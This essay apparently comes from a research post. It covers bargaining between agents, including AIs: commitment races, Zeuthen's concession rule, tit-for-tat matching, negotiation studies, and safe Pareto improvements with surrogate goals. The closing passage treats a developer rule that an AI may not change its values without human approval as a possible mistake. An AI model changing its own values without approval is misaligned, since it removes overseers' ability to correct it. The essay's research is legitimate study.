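Another commenter points out that, as in any commitment race, player 2 has the same reason as player 1 to fix its policy without regard to the other's. DiGiovanni (2023) develops this objection in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, where he considers the policy of making a fair demand and rejecting unfair ones in proportion to their unfairness. This policy avoids conflict if nearly all capable agents adopt it and agree on what is fair, or if counterparts choose their best response to it. DiGiovanni finds neither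 assumption plausible.

The first assumption would hold if sufficiently intelligent agents all reasoned about bargaining in the same way. DiGiovanni replies that agents may have to commit before they are that intelligent. Even agents with the same theory of rational choice may differ in their models of the situation and their expectations about others. He expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but he doesn't think this policy guarantees it.

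He objects to the descending list because a counterpart may refuse to take part. Suppose Friendly, an AI that shares human values, bargains with a misaligned AI called Clippy. Clippy is confident that Friendly would back down in an ordinary confrontation. It also expects that Friendly would demand more if both used descending lists, because Friendly would no longer fear a damaging conflict, so Clippy opts out. Friendly could promise not to raise its demands if Clippy takes part, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded without the lists.

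Player 2 can gain from an unfair demand without being sure that player 1 will give way. Suppose player 2 must commit itself now and thinks there is a 20% chance that player 1 always concedes and an 80% chance that it refuses at random. Committing to Stravinsky is worth almost 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 to player 2, more than the 1 it would get from Bach. Participants in the discussion under Yudkowsky's post anticipated this problem and noted that the penalty must be steep enough that a few exploitable agents do not make skewed norms profitable for everyone. In this example, a player 1 that refuses at random would have to accept Stravinsky less than 37.5% of the time to deter player 2. If player 2 thought the chance that player 1 always concedes was above one half, even certain refusal in the other case would not deter it.

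The same difficulty arises when both sides commit before either can verify what the other has done. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives the example of two AIs that each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource. It proposes research on changes to bargaining that leave every party better off whatever its original strategy. In a 2026 discussion of the agenda, a critic argued that smart agents could solve the problem by conceding at random. DiGiovanni replied that it is irrational to threaten an agent known to follow this rule, but the counterpart may have committed itself when it expected a different policy. If player 2 bound itself to Stravinsky because it expected a flexible player 1, random refusal can no longer change its demand. Player 1 then gets about 1 instead of the 2 it would have got by giving way.

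## Conceding only in step with the counterpart

Random refusal works only if player 1 knows roughly how much player 2 gains from its demand. In many negotiations, each side sees only the other's offers. Player 1 can still protect itself by conceding only after player 2 does, and by about as much. Player 2 then can't collect a long run of concessions just by waiting.

A choice between two concerts doesn't allow gradual concessions, so suppose the players negotiate over how to weight the coin that chooses the concert. If the coin lands on Bach with probability *p*, the expected payoffs are still 2 + 2*p* for player 1 and 2 − *p* for player 2. Player 1 opens by demanding *p* = 1 and player 2 by demanding *p* = 0. If they never agree, both get 0.

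### Zeuthen's rule

The *monotonic concession protocol* is a set of rules for negotiating by gradual concession. Rosenschein and Zlotkin gave it this name in 1994, though the ideas are older, as Endriss notes in *Bilateral Negotiation* (2006). It runs as follows:

1. Both agents propose a deal at the same time.
2. If either agent likes the other's proposal at least as much as its own, they have an agreement.
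3. If not, each agent either repeats its proposal or makes one that gives the other agent more. It can't return to a less generous proposal.
4. If neither agent concedes in a round, the talks end without a deal.

With a finite list of possible deals, the talks must end, because the agents eventually run out of concessions. The protocol leaves open who should concede. The usual answer comes from the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen and depends on a quantity called *risk*. When the no-deal payoff is zero, lecture notes from the University of Freiburg (2004) define it for agent *i* as

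risk*ᵢ* = [*uᵢ*(own offer) − *uᵢ*(other's offer)] ÷ *uᵢ*(own offer)

An agent's risk is the share of its own demand that it would lose by accepting the other's offer. It is also the largest chance of breakdown worth running to get its full demand. If the other side has conceded little so far, the agent has little to lose from a breakdown, so its risk is high. The agent with the lower risk should concede just enough to make the other agent's risk the lower one.

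The table shows a run in which the players change *p* in steps of 0.1 and settle ties by tossing a coin.

| Round | Player 1 offers | Player 2 offers | Risk of player 1 | Risk of player 2 | Who concedes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | player 1, by a toss |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.47 | 0.45 | player 2 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.39 | player 1 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.28 | player 2 |
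| 5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.19 | player 1 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.07 | 0.06 | player 2 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | | | agreement |

They settle on the fair coin because it is the Nash solution. Player 1's risk is 1 minus the ratio of its payoff from player 2's offer to its payoff from its own, and player 2's risk is defined in the same way. Player 1's risk is lower exactly when its offer has the smaller product of the two players' payoffs, called the Nash product. So the player whose offer has the smaller Nash product always concedes, and the offers move towards the one with the largest product. Two players who follow Zeuthen's rule have in effect accepted the Nash norm, which a utilitarian and an egalitarian might both object to.

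The protocol also doesn't force anyone to follow the rule. In an example from the Freiburg notes, two players divide five units. Player 1 demands all five and never concedes, while player 2 gives up one unit every round. These strategies are in equilibrium, and player 1 gets everything.

Finally, the players must know each other's payoffs to compare risks, which gives them a reason to lie about their own. Suppose player 2 claims that Bach is worth 0 to it rather than 1. Its risk in the first round is then 1, against 0.5 for player 1, so player 1 concedes. Any value of *p* above 0 now appears to give a smaller product of payoffs than Stravinsky, so player 1 keeps conceding until it reaches *p* = 0. The lie raises player 2's payoff from 1.5 to 2 and lowers player 1's from 3 to 2.

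### Copying the other side's concessions

A simpler policy needs only the offers themselves. *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents* (Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, 1998) describes tactics for software agents that negotiate over services. An agent can base its next offer on the time left, its remaining resources, the counterpart's behaviour or a mix of these. The behaviour-based tactics are forms of tit-for-tat. One copies the counterpart's last concession as a percentage. Another copies the amount and adds a small random change, which can help break a stalemate. A third copies the counterpart's average percentage change over several recent offers.

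The agreed price depends on whether a seller copies the amount or the percentage of the buyer's concessions. Suppose a seller asks for 100 and a buyer offers 50, then raises its offer to 55. A seller that copies the amount comes down by 5, to 95. A seller that copies the percentage multiplies its price by 50/55 and asks for 90.9. If the buyer keeps raising its offer, the first seller meets it at 75 and the second at 70.7.

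In the running game, the players could match three different things, and each leads to a different coin.

| What the players match | Final chance of Bach | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| The change in the coin | 1/2 | 3, 1.5 |
| The payoff each gives up | 2/3 | 3.33, 1.33 |
| The payoff each gives the other | 1/3 | 2.67, 1.67 |

Players who disagree about which outcomes are fair can also disagree about which concessions are equal. Player 1 can reasonably argue that concessions are equal when both sides lose the same amount by making them, and player 2 that they are equal when both sides gain the same amount from receiving them. If each follows its own measure, each answers the other's change in the coin with one half as large. An opening concession of 0.1 from player 1 leads to 0.05, then 0.025, and so on, for a total of 0.2. The offers stay 0.8 apart, although both players believe they have matched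 every concession in full.

The players can avoid this stalemate by agreeing on a measure before they start. But if player 2 will accept any reasonable measure, player 1 can exploit that flexibility, just as it can exploit flexibility about norms, by insisting on counting what each side gives up. Player 2 then gets 1.33 instead of 1.5.

### Getting started and keeping going

If two agents only match each other's concessions, neither will concede first. The psychologist Charles Osgood addressed this problem in the nuclear arms race with a method called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction (GRIT), which he set out in a 1962 book. As Peace Magazine's *Escalation or Reconciliation* describes it, one side announces a small conciliatory step, then takes it without waiting for the other. If the other side reciprocates, the next step is larger.

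Each step has to be small and reversible enough not to endanger the side that takes it, as the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions 50 Years Ago and Today* explains. The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit* (1961) reports two examples from a discussion with Osgood: withdrawing from some foreign bases, and making the early-warning system two-way to show that the country did not intend to strike first. The Belfer Center connects the method with President Kennedy's 1963 initiative towards the Soviet Union and notes that Kennedy knew Osgood's book. One such success can't show how often the method works. According to *Unilateral Initiatives*, the method's supporters accept that the first step is risky but consider this risk smaller than that of continuing to arm.

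The same comparison favours a first step in the running game, where two players who wait forever get nothing. If player 1 lowers its demand from *p* = 1 to 0.9 and stops there, player 2 can gain at most 0.1 by accepting the concession and giving nothing back. But if player 1 makes another such concession whenever the talks stall, player 2 can wait for ten of them and get Stravinsky every time. Player 1 therefore needs to limit the total it will concede unprompted, and it should expect an informed counterpart to take the full amount.

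Small errors can stall matching even after a good start. Suppose each player perceives only 90% of the other's concession and matches what it perceives. If the first step is 0.05, each later step is 10% smaller than the one before, so the steps total 0.05 ÷ 0.1 = 0.5 and the offers never get closer than 0.5.

A player can correct for this by returning a ninth more than it perceives. The correction is easy to exploit, but the resulting loss is small. If player 2's concessions are in fact perfectly clear, player 2 can return 90% of what it receives and still look like an honest matcher. The coin then ends up at *p* = 0.47, and player 1 loses about 0.05.

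A matcher can lose much more by forgiving a counterpart's retreats. A retreat might be a mistake, so a tolerant matcher ignores it. But if the matcher measures every concession from the counterpart's previous offer, the counterpart can retreat by 0.1, come back by 0.1 to receive a matching concession, and repeat. Measuring from the counterpart's best offer so far prevents this, but it makes the matcher slower to react to a counterpart that has retreated for good.

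### How matching works with people

Mertes, Kunz and Hüffmeier (2023), in *A Deep Dive Into Distributive Concession Making and the Likelihood of Impasses*, tested matching concessions on 173 people who believed they were buying a factory from another participant in an online chat. The seller was really the experimenter, following a script. The buyer could instead build a new factory for 30 million euros, and the seller had another offer of 12 million. The buyer's opening offer was 11 million and the seller's was 31 million, and the talks ran for up to six rounds. In each round, the seller stated the size of the buyer's latest concession and of its own, which was either equal to the buyer's or a quarter as large.

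| Seller's concessions | Talks that failed |
|---|---|
| Equal in all six rounds | 14.0% |
| A quarter in rounds 1–3, then equal | 32.6% |
| Equal in rounds 1–3, then a quarter | 30.2% |
| A quarter in all six rounds | 68.2% |

The order of the concessions made no significant difference, although buyers found the seller more competitive when it started with the small ones. Mertes and colleagues conclude that the talks failed because buyers were getting less, rather than because the seller had broken a norm of reciprocity. Their evidence on the norm is indirect, since they inferred a breach from how competitive buyers found the seller.

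Matching was also better for the seller. If the offers always met halfway, at 21 million, the seller would gain 9 million over its alternative in 86% of cases, an average gain of 7.7 million across all cases. With quarter-size concessions, its average gain would be only 5.7 million, even if every buyer who agreed paid the full 30 million.

Earlier research was more favourable to toughness. *Being tough or being nice?* (Hüffmeier, Freund and colleagues, 2014) combined 34 studies of negotiations in which one side's gain was the other's loss. Hard bargainers got better economic results than soft bargainers but left worse feelings behind. Soft bargainers earned most when they accurately reciprocated the other side's concessions, as Osgood's theory predicts. Contrary to the theory, however, they did not do better than hard bargainers when an impasse was likely and costly.

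The design of the experiments may explain part of the conflict. In *Negotiation Impasses*, Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla (2021) found that the tasks used to study failed talks push people towards agreement. If participants will agree to almost anything, toughness looks safer than it is. The factory experiment may have the opposite bias, because buyers received 15 euros whatever happened and so lost nothing by walking away from a good deal.

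### How matching does in tournaments

Software tournaments show more clearly who gains from whom. Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker (2011), in *Towards a Quantitative Concession-Based Classification Method of Negotiation Strategies*, measured how much 13 negotiating agents conceded to two simple opponents. A *hardliner* repeats the offer that is best for itself until the deadline, and a *linear conceder* steadily lowers its demand. An agent's *concession rate* is the most it offered to give up, as a fraction of what it would lose by accepting the deal that is best for the opponent. In the running game, if player 1 offers a fair coin, its concession rate is (4 − 3) ÷ (4 − 2) = 0.5.

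Baarslag and colleagues sorted the agents into four types:

- *matchers* concede to a conceder but not to a hardliner
- *inverters* concede to a hardliner but not to a conceder
- *conceders* give way to both
- *competitors* give way to neither

Only one of the 13 agents was a matcher, a simple tit-for-tat agent that the researchers added. Its concession rate was 0.42 against the conceder and 0.01 against the hardliner. None of the seven entrants in the 2010 Automated Negotiating Agents Competition was a matcher. The winner, Agent K, was a competitor, with rates of 0.12 and 0.18. Yushu, an inverter that came second, had rates of 0.11 and 0.95. The top four agents all conceded very little to the conceder, and Baarslag and colleagues think that tit-for-tat does poorly in tournaments because it fails to exploit opponents that concede readily.

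In *Evaluating practical negotiating agents*, Baarslag, Fujita and colleagues (2013) report that a tit-for-tat agent came seventh of the eight finalists in the 2011 competition, with an average score of 0.678 out of 1. The fourth-placed agent's score of 0.681 was not significantly higher. The winner, HardHeaded, scored 0.749.

This agent, Nice Tit-for-Tat, included several of the repairs described above. It treated a retreat as a mistake and made larger concessions when time was running out. Its concession rate was 0.88 against a hardliner and 0.17 against a linear conceder, so despite its name it had become an inverter. The repairs that keep a matcher from getting stuck had also removed most of the agent's protection against a counterpart that never moves.

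Gahboninho, the runner-up, opened with a few small concessions to find out whether it could exploit its opponent. If the opponent was cooperative or was trying to learn from its behaviour, Gahboninho conceded almost nothing from then on. If the opponent proved even more stubborn than Gahboninho, Gahboninho gave way to avoid a breakdown. It won the qualifying round with a score of 0.756, but conceded 0.91 to a hardliner.

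One scenario from the final, Nice or Die, resembles a clash of fairness norms. The agents could agree on 0.3 each, or on either of two deals that gave one of them 1 and the other 0.16. The equal deal is best for the worse-off side but has the smallest total. HardHeaded averaged 0.571 here and Nice Tit-for-Tat 0.425. Toughness alone was not enough to do well, since an agent that never accepted less than 0.7 came last with 0.137.

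These results are better evidence of the value of exploiting others than of the danger of being exploited. Agents could not carry information between negotiations, so an opponent could not learn over many meetings that an agent matched concessions, and then adjust to it.

### The opening demand

Matching concessions limits what a counterpart can gain once the talks have begun, but it does not adjust for the opening demands. Suppose two players are dividing 100 points, and one opens by demanding 90 and the other 50. Their demands total 140, so together they must give up 40 points. If they concede equally, they end at 70 and 30. The player who asked for an equal split receives less than a third, even though the other matched every concession.

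In general, a player who opens at *a* against a counterpart who opens at *b* ends with (100 + *a* − *b*) ÷ 2. Each extra point in the player's opening demand therefore adds half a point to their final share, as long as the talks don't fail.

People benefit from high openings too. *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025) combined 374 effects from 90 studies. In negotiations that ended in a deal, ambitious first offers improved the result by 1.14 standard deviations compared with moderate ones. They also led to fewer deals, by 0.42 standard deviations, though this estimate uses only 13 of the effects. In two further experiments, the researchers traced the failures to anger. Both the benefit and the harm were smaller in more complex negotiations.

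A matcher's simplest defence is to open as high as the counterpart. If both players demand 90, equal steps take them to 50 each, but they start 80 points apart instead of 40, and both now risk an angry refusal.

A matcher can also give no credit for concessions above some ceiling. Suppose it demands 50 and ignores everything its counterpart gives up until the counterpart's demand falls to 60. They are then 10 points apart, and equal steps leave the counterpart with 55 and the matcher with 45. Raising the ceiling to 70 would give the counterpart 60. So against a counterpart that knows the ceiling, the matcher loses half a point for each point the ceiling is raised. But with the ceiling at 60, a counterpart that sincerely believes 70 is fair, and will not go below it, never earns a concession, and the talks break down.

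Zeuthen's rule avoids the problem differently, because any pair of opening offers on either side of the Nash solution leads to that solution. A more extreme opening therefore gains nothing, and an exploiter has to lie about its payoffs instead.

### Adding norms in step

A player can apply the same idea to its acceptance set by adding a norm only after its counterpart has added one. Suppose player 1 starts with the utilitarian norm and player 2 with the egalitarian one. If player 1 adds the egalitarian norm first, it gives player 2 everything player 2 asked for, and player 2 has no reason to concede anything in return. Adding the Nash norm instead is a smaller concession. Once both players have added it, it is the only norm they share, and they toss a fair coin, for payoffs of (3, 1.5).

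Conceding only in step with the counterpart halves what a strategic player 2 can gain by insisting on the egalitarian norm. Player 2 gets a payoff of 1 against a player 1 that holds firmly to the utilitarian norm, 1.5 against one that adds norms in step, and 2 against one that accepts every norm at once.

Whether player 1 should prefer matching depends on whether honest egalitarians will compromise. Of the ten player 2s in the earlier example, four are honest egalitarians and six choose whatever pays best. The six start with the egalitarian norm, add the Nash norm and toss the coin, so player 1 gets 3 from each. If the honest egalitarians never add a norm, player 1 gets nothing from them and averages 1.8, which is worse than the 2.4 it would get by being firm or the 2.8 from random refusal. If all four accept the Nash norm as a compromise, player 1 averages 3, which is better than either.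 If only three accept it, the average is 2.7, slightly below random refusal.

Player 1 also has to recognise when player 2 has added a norm, and it can't see player 2's acceptance set. Player 2 can say that it now accepts the Nash norm whether or not it does. Player 2's behaviour is better evidence, but only when the new norm and the old one recommend different things. If the coin lands on Stravinsky, player 2 goes where it wanted to go anyway, so only a toss that lands on Bach tests whether it has accepted the new norm. There is a one in eight chance that none of three tosses lands on Bach.

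*A Data-Driven Method for Recognizing Automated Negotiation Strategies* (2021) trains a detector on sequences of bids from past negotiations to recognise which strategy from a known pool an opponent is using. With a longer record of player 2's offers, a similar detector could estimate which set of norms best fits them, and whether that set has grown. It would be less reliable if player 2 followed norms missing from the pool.

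No such detector can distinguish a norm that player 2 has newly adopted from one it had been hiding. A strategic player 2 may have been willing to toss a coin from the start but presented itself as strictly egalitarian so that it could later offer the coin toss as a concession. This repeats the opening-demand problem, and matching the concession would reward the kind of skewed fairness claim that Yudkowsky warned about in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*.

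Player 1 could remove the incentive by refusing at random, agreeing to the coin in slightly less than two thirds of the weeks and playing Bach in the rest. But an honest player 2 that refuses Bach would incur the same penalty, and player 1 would get about 2 from playing with it instead of 3. To avoid this loss, player 1 would have to know before the talks which norms player 2 was willing to accept. It can't learn that from offers, though agents that can read each other's programs might be able to check.

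## Acceptance sets that depend on the counterpart's own

Agents that can read each other's programs can make their own acceptance sets depend on what they find there.

Game theorists study this possibility with *program games*. Each party submits a computer program to play an underlying game on its behalf. Each program receives the other's source code as input and returns an action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, a program might cooperate if the other program's code is identical to its own and defect otherwise. If both parties submit this program, both cooperate, and neither could gain by submitting a different one.

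Bargaining can still break down when agents can read each other's code. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) illustrates this with a Scheduling Game, in which two AI assistants each choose a slot for a meeting between their principals.

| | Player 2 picks slot 1 | Player 2 picks slot 2 | Player 2 picks slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
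| **Player 1 picks slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 picks slot 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 picks slot 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose player 1 expects player 2 to submit a program that picks slot 2 unless player 1's program is "always slot 1", in which case it picks slot 1. Player 1's best reply is "always slot 1". If player 2 reasons the same way, it submits "always slot 2", and the meeting never happens. DiGiovanni and colleagues call this a *subjective equilibrium*. Each player's program is the best reply to what that player believes the other will submit, but those beliefs may be wrong.

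### Renegotiating after a clash

A *renegotiation program* contains a *default program*, the one its party would otherwise have submitted. When two renegotiation programs meet, each computes the outcome of running the two defaults against each other. If that outcome would waste some of the gains and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise they play their defaults. In the Scheduling Game, both programs might replace any mismatch with slot 3, so each party gets 1 instead of 0.

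If both parties convert their programs in this way, neither can end up worse off, whatever defaults they started with. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the term *safe Pareto improvement* in 2022 for changes with this property. For instance, two countries about to fight over a territory could instead hold a lottery in which each country's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. They don't have to agree on what a fair division would be.

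They do have to agree on the improvement. In the running game, player 1 could propose replacing every missed concert with Bach, and player 2 could propose Stravinsky. Their proposals would then clash just as their demands did.

DiGiovanni and colleagues reduce this problem with *conditional set-valued renegotiation*, in which each program can propose many outcomes at once:

1. Each program works out what the two defaults would do against each other.
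2. Each program announces a set of outcomes that it would accept instead. These must be at least as good for both parties as the default outcome. The set can depend on the rule the other program uses to choose its own set.
3. The programs look for outcomes that are in both sets. If there are none, they play their defaults.
4. If there are some, a *selection function* picks one that is efficient among them, and both programs play their part in it.

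Against any other kind of program, a program of this type plays its default.

Both programs must use the same selection function, but DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that the parties have no reason to fight over it. A party that dislikes how a function chooses can compensate by changing its set. Agreeing on a function is then a pure coordination problem, like agreeing on a programming language.

### Why the sets need to be conditional

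Adding an outcome to an acceptance set can help against one counterpart and hurt against another. Suppose player 1 in the Scheduling Game would accept a lottery worth (2, 0.8) in place of a mismatch and is considering also accepting slot 3. The table shows player 1's payoff.

| Player 1's set | Player 2 accepts only slot 3 | Player 2 accepts the lottery and slot 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The lottery only | 0 | 2 |
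| The lottery and slot 3 | 1 | 1 or 2 |
| The lottery, plus slot 3 if there is no other overlap | 1 | 2 |

If player 1 always accepts slot 3, it avoids breakdown with the stricter player 2. But with the more flexible player 2, it may get slot 3 instead of the lottery. Player 1 does better with the lottery and player 2 does better with slot 3, so the selection function could pick either. Player 1 can avoid this loss by making its acceptance set depend on player 2's.

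A norm-adaptive agent faces the same problem in the running game. Once player 1 accepts the egalitarian norm, it may end up at Stravinsky with a player 2 that would have accepted Bach. If player 1 could read player 2's program, it could accept Stravinsky only from a program that never accepts Bach.

This works well if player 2's program is already fixed, but otherwise player 2 can get Stravinsky by submitting a program that never accepts Bach. Conditional sets therefore don't prevent exploitation unless player 1 also limits what it gives to a counterpart that refuses everything else.

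### How far each party can safely concede

DiGiovanni and colleagues set the limit at the *Pareto meet minimum*, the pair of payoffs that gives each party its lowest payoff from any efficient outcome. The efficient outcomes in the Scheduling Game run from (3, 1) to (1, 3), so the minimum is (1, 1), which the players can reach by meeting in slot 3. In the running game, the efficient outcomes run from (4, 1) to (2, 2), so the minimum is (2, 1).

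Each player therefore gets what it would have got by giving way entirely, whereas two firm players who clash get (0, 0). No single concert gives payoffs of (2, 1), but a shared lottery that includes some missed concerts can.

To secure this minimum, each player adds a range of outcomes to its set. If the programs would otherwise end at (0, 0), the ranges are as follows:

- Player 1 adds the outcomes that give player 2 exactly 1 and itself at least 2, from (2, 1) to (4, 1).
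- Player 2 adds the outcomes that give player 1 exactly 2 and itself at least 1, from (2, 1) to (2, 2).

The ranges overlap only at (2, 1). The right range depends on what the programs would otherwise have agreed on, which is another reason the sets must be conditional.

Adding the range to player 1's acceptance set doesn't reward player 2 for demanding Stravinsky, because player 2 gets only 1 from any outcome in it, the same as from accepting Bach. If player 1 also accepted (2.5, 1.2), a player 2 that would otherwise have accepted Bach could refuse it and get 1.2 instead.

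The payoffs are the same as under Armstrong's method, and neither side has to abandon its norm. The payoffs (2, 1) are better than (0, 0) by the sum, the minimum and the product, so a convinced utilitarian and a convinced egalitarian can both accept them as a fallback.

### Theorem 3

DiGiovanni and colleagues go further than Yudkowsky and Armstrong by giving conditions under which each party would choose to concede this far on its own. Their Theorem 3 assumes that the parties can reach intermediate payoffs, for instance through lotteries, and that the selection function is *transitive*. Transitivity means that if the programs add outcomes that are at least as good for both parties as the function's original selection, its new selection is also at least as good for both.

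The theorem also requires each party to be certain of two things about the other's program:

- If the program doesn't renegotiate, it treats a renegotiation program exactly as it would treat that program's default.
- If the party adds its range of outcomes, the other program's set either stays the same or gains some of those outcomes.

In other words, nobody expects to be punished for renegotiating or for offering the fallback. Suppose some party gets less than its minimum in a subjective equilibrium. By Theorem 3, if all parties add their ranges, the new programs are also a subjective equilibrium under the same beliefs, and every party gets at least its minimum.

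To see why, compare player 1's results with and without the added range, against any program that player 2 might have submitted. There are three cases:

- Player 2's program accepts none of the added outcomes. Nothing changes.
- It accepts some of them, and the programs would otherwise have failed to agree. They now settle on one of the added outcomes, which is at least as good for player 1 as the default.
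- It accepts some of them, but the programs would have agreed anyway. Because the selection function is transitive, the new agreement is at least as good for player 1 as the old one.

Neither player ever loses by adding its range, so neither needs to know how likely each case is. Sometimes a player gains nothing by adding it, so DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that a player indifferent between two programs chooses the one with the larger set.

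### Nothing above the floor is guaranteed

The players could do much better than the minimum. A fair coin flip would give them (3, 1.5). Perhaps they could get close to this by renegotiating repeatedly, with each round improving on the last.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that in a bargaining problem, however many rounds there are, some beliefs that satisfy the theorem's assumptions leave both parties only slightly above the floor. Suppose player 1 expects player 2 to concede a little more each round and to accept almost (4, 1) in the last one. Player 1's best reply is to make tiny concessions of its own, so that player 2's payoff rises only from 1 to 1.01. If player 2 has similar expectations about player 1, the players finish very close to (2, 1), even though both conceded something in every round.

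### How a floor changes demands

Theorem 3 takes the parties' beliefs as given. It doesn't address whether they would demand more once they know that they will lose less from a clash. The following original calculations test this in the game between firm and flexible players. The only change is that two firm players now get (2, 1) instead of (0, 0).

| | Player 2 firm | Player 2 flexible |
|---|---|---|
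| **Player 1 firm** | 2, 1 | 4, 1 |
| **Player 1 flexible** | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

Being firm still gives a player a better outcome than being flexible when the counterpart is flexible, and it no longer gives a worse one when the counterpart is firm. Firmness is therefore *weakly dominant* for both players, meaning it is never worse than flexibility and sometimes better.

If both are firm, they get (2, 1), a quarter less than the 8/3 and 4/3 they expected without a floor in the equilibrium where each was firm a third of the time. The combinations with one firm and one flexible player are still equilibria, but the flexible player gains nothing by staying flexible. If it sees any chance that the other will be flexible, it does better to be firm.

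The floor does harm only by changing what the players demand. If a share *s* of the agents on each side is firm, the average payoffs are:

- without the floor: 3 − 3*s*² for player 1 and 1.5 − 1.5*s*² for player 2
- with the floor: 3 − *s*² for player 1 and 1.5 − 0.5*s*² for player 2

If a third of the agents are firm in both cases, the floor raises the averages from 2.67 and 1.33 to 2.89 and 1.44. Both sides benefit as long as the share of firm agents stays below about 58%. Above that, the losses from extra clashes exceed the gains from the floor.

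A fallback slightly worse than the floor would give the players some reason to avoid a clash. The next table shows the equilibrium in which both players randomize, for fallbacks worth different fractions of (2, 1).

| Payoffs after a clash | Chance that each player is firm | Expected payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 33% | 2.67, 1.33 |
| 1, 0.5 | 50% | 2.50, 1.25 |
| 1.8, 0.9 | 83% | 2.17, 1.08 |
| 2, 1 | 100% | 2, 1 |

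In this equilibrium, every improvement in the fallback leaves both players worse off because they clash so much more often. A small penalty doesn't help much, since neither player knows whether the other will be firm, and the chance of meeting a flexible counterpart outweighs it.

The floor looks better when some counterparts would insist in any case. In the earlier example with four honest egalitarians and six strategic player 2s, suppose all ten know that player 1 is firm. Player 1 gets 2 from each egalitarian if their programs accept the fallback, and 4 from each strategic player if they go to Bach. Its average is then 3.2, compared with 2.8 under random refusal.

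However, the six strategic player 2s get 1 whether they accept Bach or insist on Stravinsky. If they all insist, player 1's average falls to 2. A small penalty does solve this problem, because these player 2s know that insisting won't get them Stravinsky. If player 1 accepts only fallbacks that give player 2 at most 0.99, these player 2s do better by accepting Bach.

### Keeping demands independent of the floor

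The Center on Long-Term Risk discusses this danger in its April 2026 agenda and compares it to moral hazard, the tendency of people with insurance to take more risks. It expects agents to join a safe Pareto improvement only if joining doesn't lead their counterparts to demand more. The agenda offers two ways to make this condition precise:

- *Participation independence*: an agent demands the same as it would have if its counterpart hadn't taken part.
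- *Foreknowledge independence*: an agent demands the same as it would have if it had known, before choosing its demands, that its counterpart wouldn't take part.

Suppose an agent demands 60% of a resource whether or not its counterpart takes part, but would demand only 50% if it knew in advance that the counterpart would stay out. This agent satisfies participation independence but not foreknowledge independence.

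In the running game, the players' payoffs depend heavily on which condition they use. If both principals submit their programs simultaneously, neither program's demands can respond to the other principal's decision to take part. The programs therefore satisfy participation independence automatically, as the Center on Long-Term Risk points out for the setting of Theorem 3. But both principals can still choose firm agents because they expect the floor to protect them, which gives payoffs of (2, 1). Under foreknowledge independence, each would choose a firm agent only a third of the time, as it would without the floor, and their average payoffs would be 2.89 and 1.44.

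The Center on Long-Term Risk considers the argument for foreknowledge independence less clear than that for participation independence. The calculation above provides an argument for foreknowledge independence, at least for this game. But the players would find it difficult to enforce. If player 2 is firm a third of the time, player 1 expects 3.33 from being firm and 2.67 from being flexible, so it has a strong incentive to break the condition. To detect the violation, player 2 would have to know what player 1 would have demanded in a situation that never arose.

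A *surrogate goal* might help in cases that involve threats. An agent builds a successor that cares slightly more about some new goal than about the agent's original one, so that anyone threatening the successor will target the new goal. If the threat is carried out, the original goal is unharmed. An agent that chooses its demands before building the successor has little reason to hold back, because it doesn't care about the new goal. The successor has more reason to hold back if the choice is left to it, because it does care about the goal being threatened.

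### What the guarantee requires

The programs must be able to read each other exactly, work out how the other would have responded to a different program, and know each other's payoffs. DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge that this is an idealisation, and suggest that countries could approximate these conditions in climate talks by passing laws that bind them only if other countries pass certain laws too. Reading a trained neural network exactly would be much harder than reading a short program. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to study whether a surrogate goal could make exact reading unnecessary, since counterparts might only need to verify that the agent's goal had changed.

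The assumption that nobody punishes the fallback offer is also doubtful. In the published version, a party that has added its range offers the fallback to any counterpart that uses this type of renegotiation, including one that has hardened its demands because of the offer. The Center on Long-Term Risk credits Lukas Finnveden with noticing that such a counterpart has little to lose, and agrees that the algorithm needs reworking because it "invites exploitation".

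Suppose player 2 can either accept Bach for a payoff of 1 or insist on Stravinsky, and thinks that player 1 will give way with probability *x*. Without a fallback, insisting has an expected payoff of 2*x*, which exceeds 1 only if *x* is above one half. With the fallback, the expected payoff is 2*x* + (1 − *x*) = 1 + *x*, which exceeds 1 whenever *x* is above zero.

One proposed fix is to offer the fallback only to a counterpart that hasn't hardened its demands in response. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects this to be straightforward but hasn't formally confirmed that it works. Even if it does, counterparts might not make such fine distinctions. An agent that stays out of these arrangements might bargain harder with anyone who joins them.

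Theorem 3 also assumes that the parties commit independently and that neither treats its own choice as evidence about the other's. If player 1 can commit publicly first, it may influence what player 2 submits. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, a summary of the theory by Macé and colleagues, mentions unpublished work on parties that move in sequence. That work needs stronger assumptions about beliefs, and its programs renegotiate only with counterparts that satisfy participation independence.

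Like random refusal, the fallback comes too late if player 2's principal has already bound its agent to play S whatever happens. The principal could have promised to drop the demand if it discovered that player 1 had made an incompatible one, but it might have refused for fear that player 1 would then demand more.

### Testing whether current models would rule it out

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that earlier systems or their developers may rule out these improvements by mistake. For example, developers might forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war then left no humans to give approval, the AI couldn't adopt a surrogate goal that would have made threats against it less destructive.

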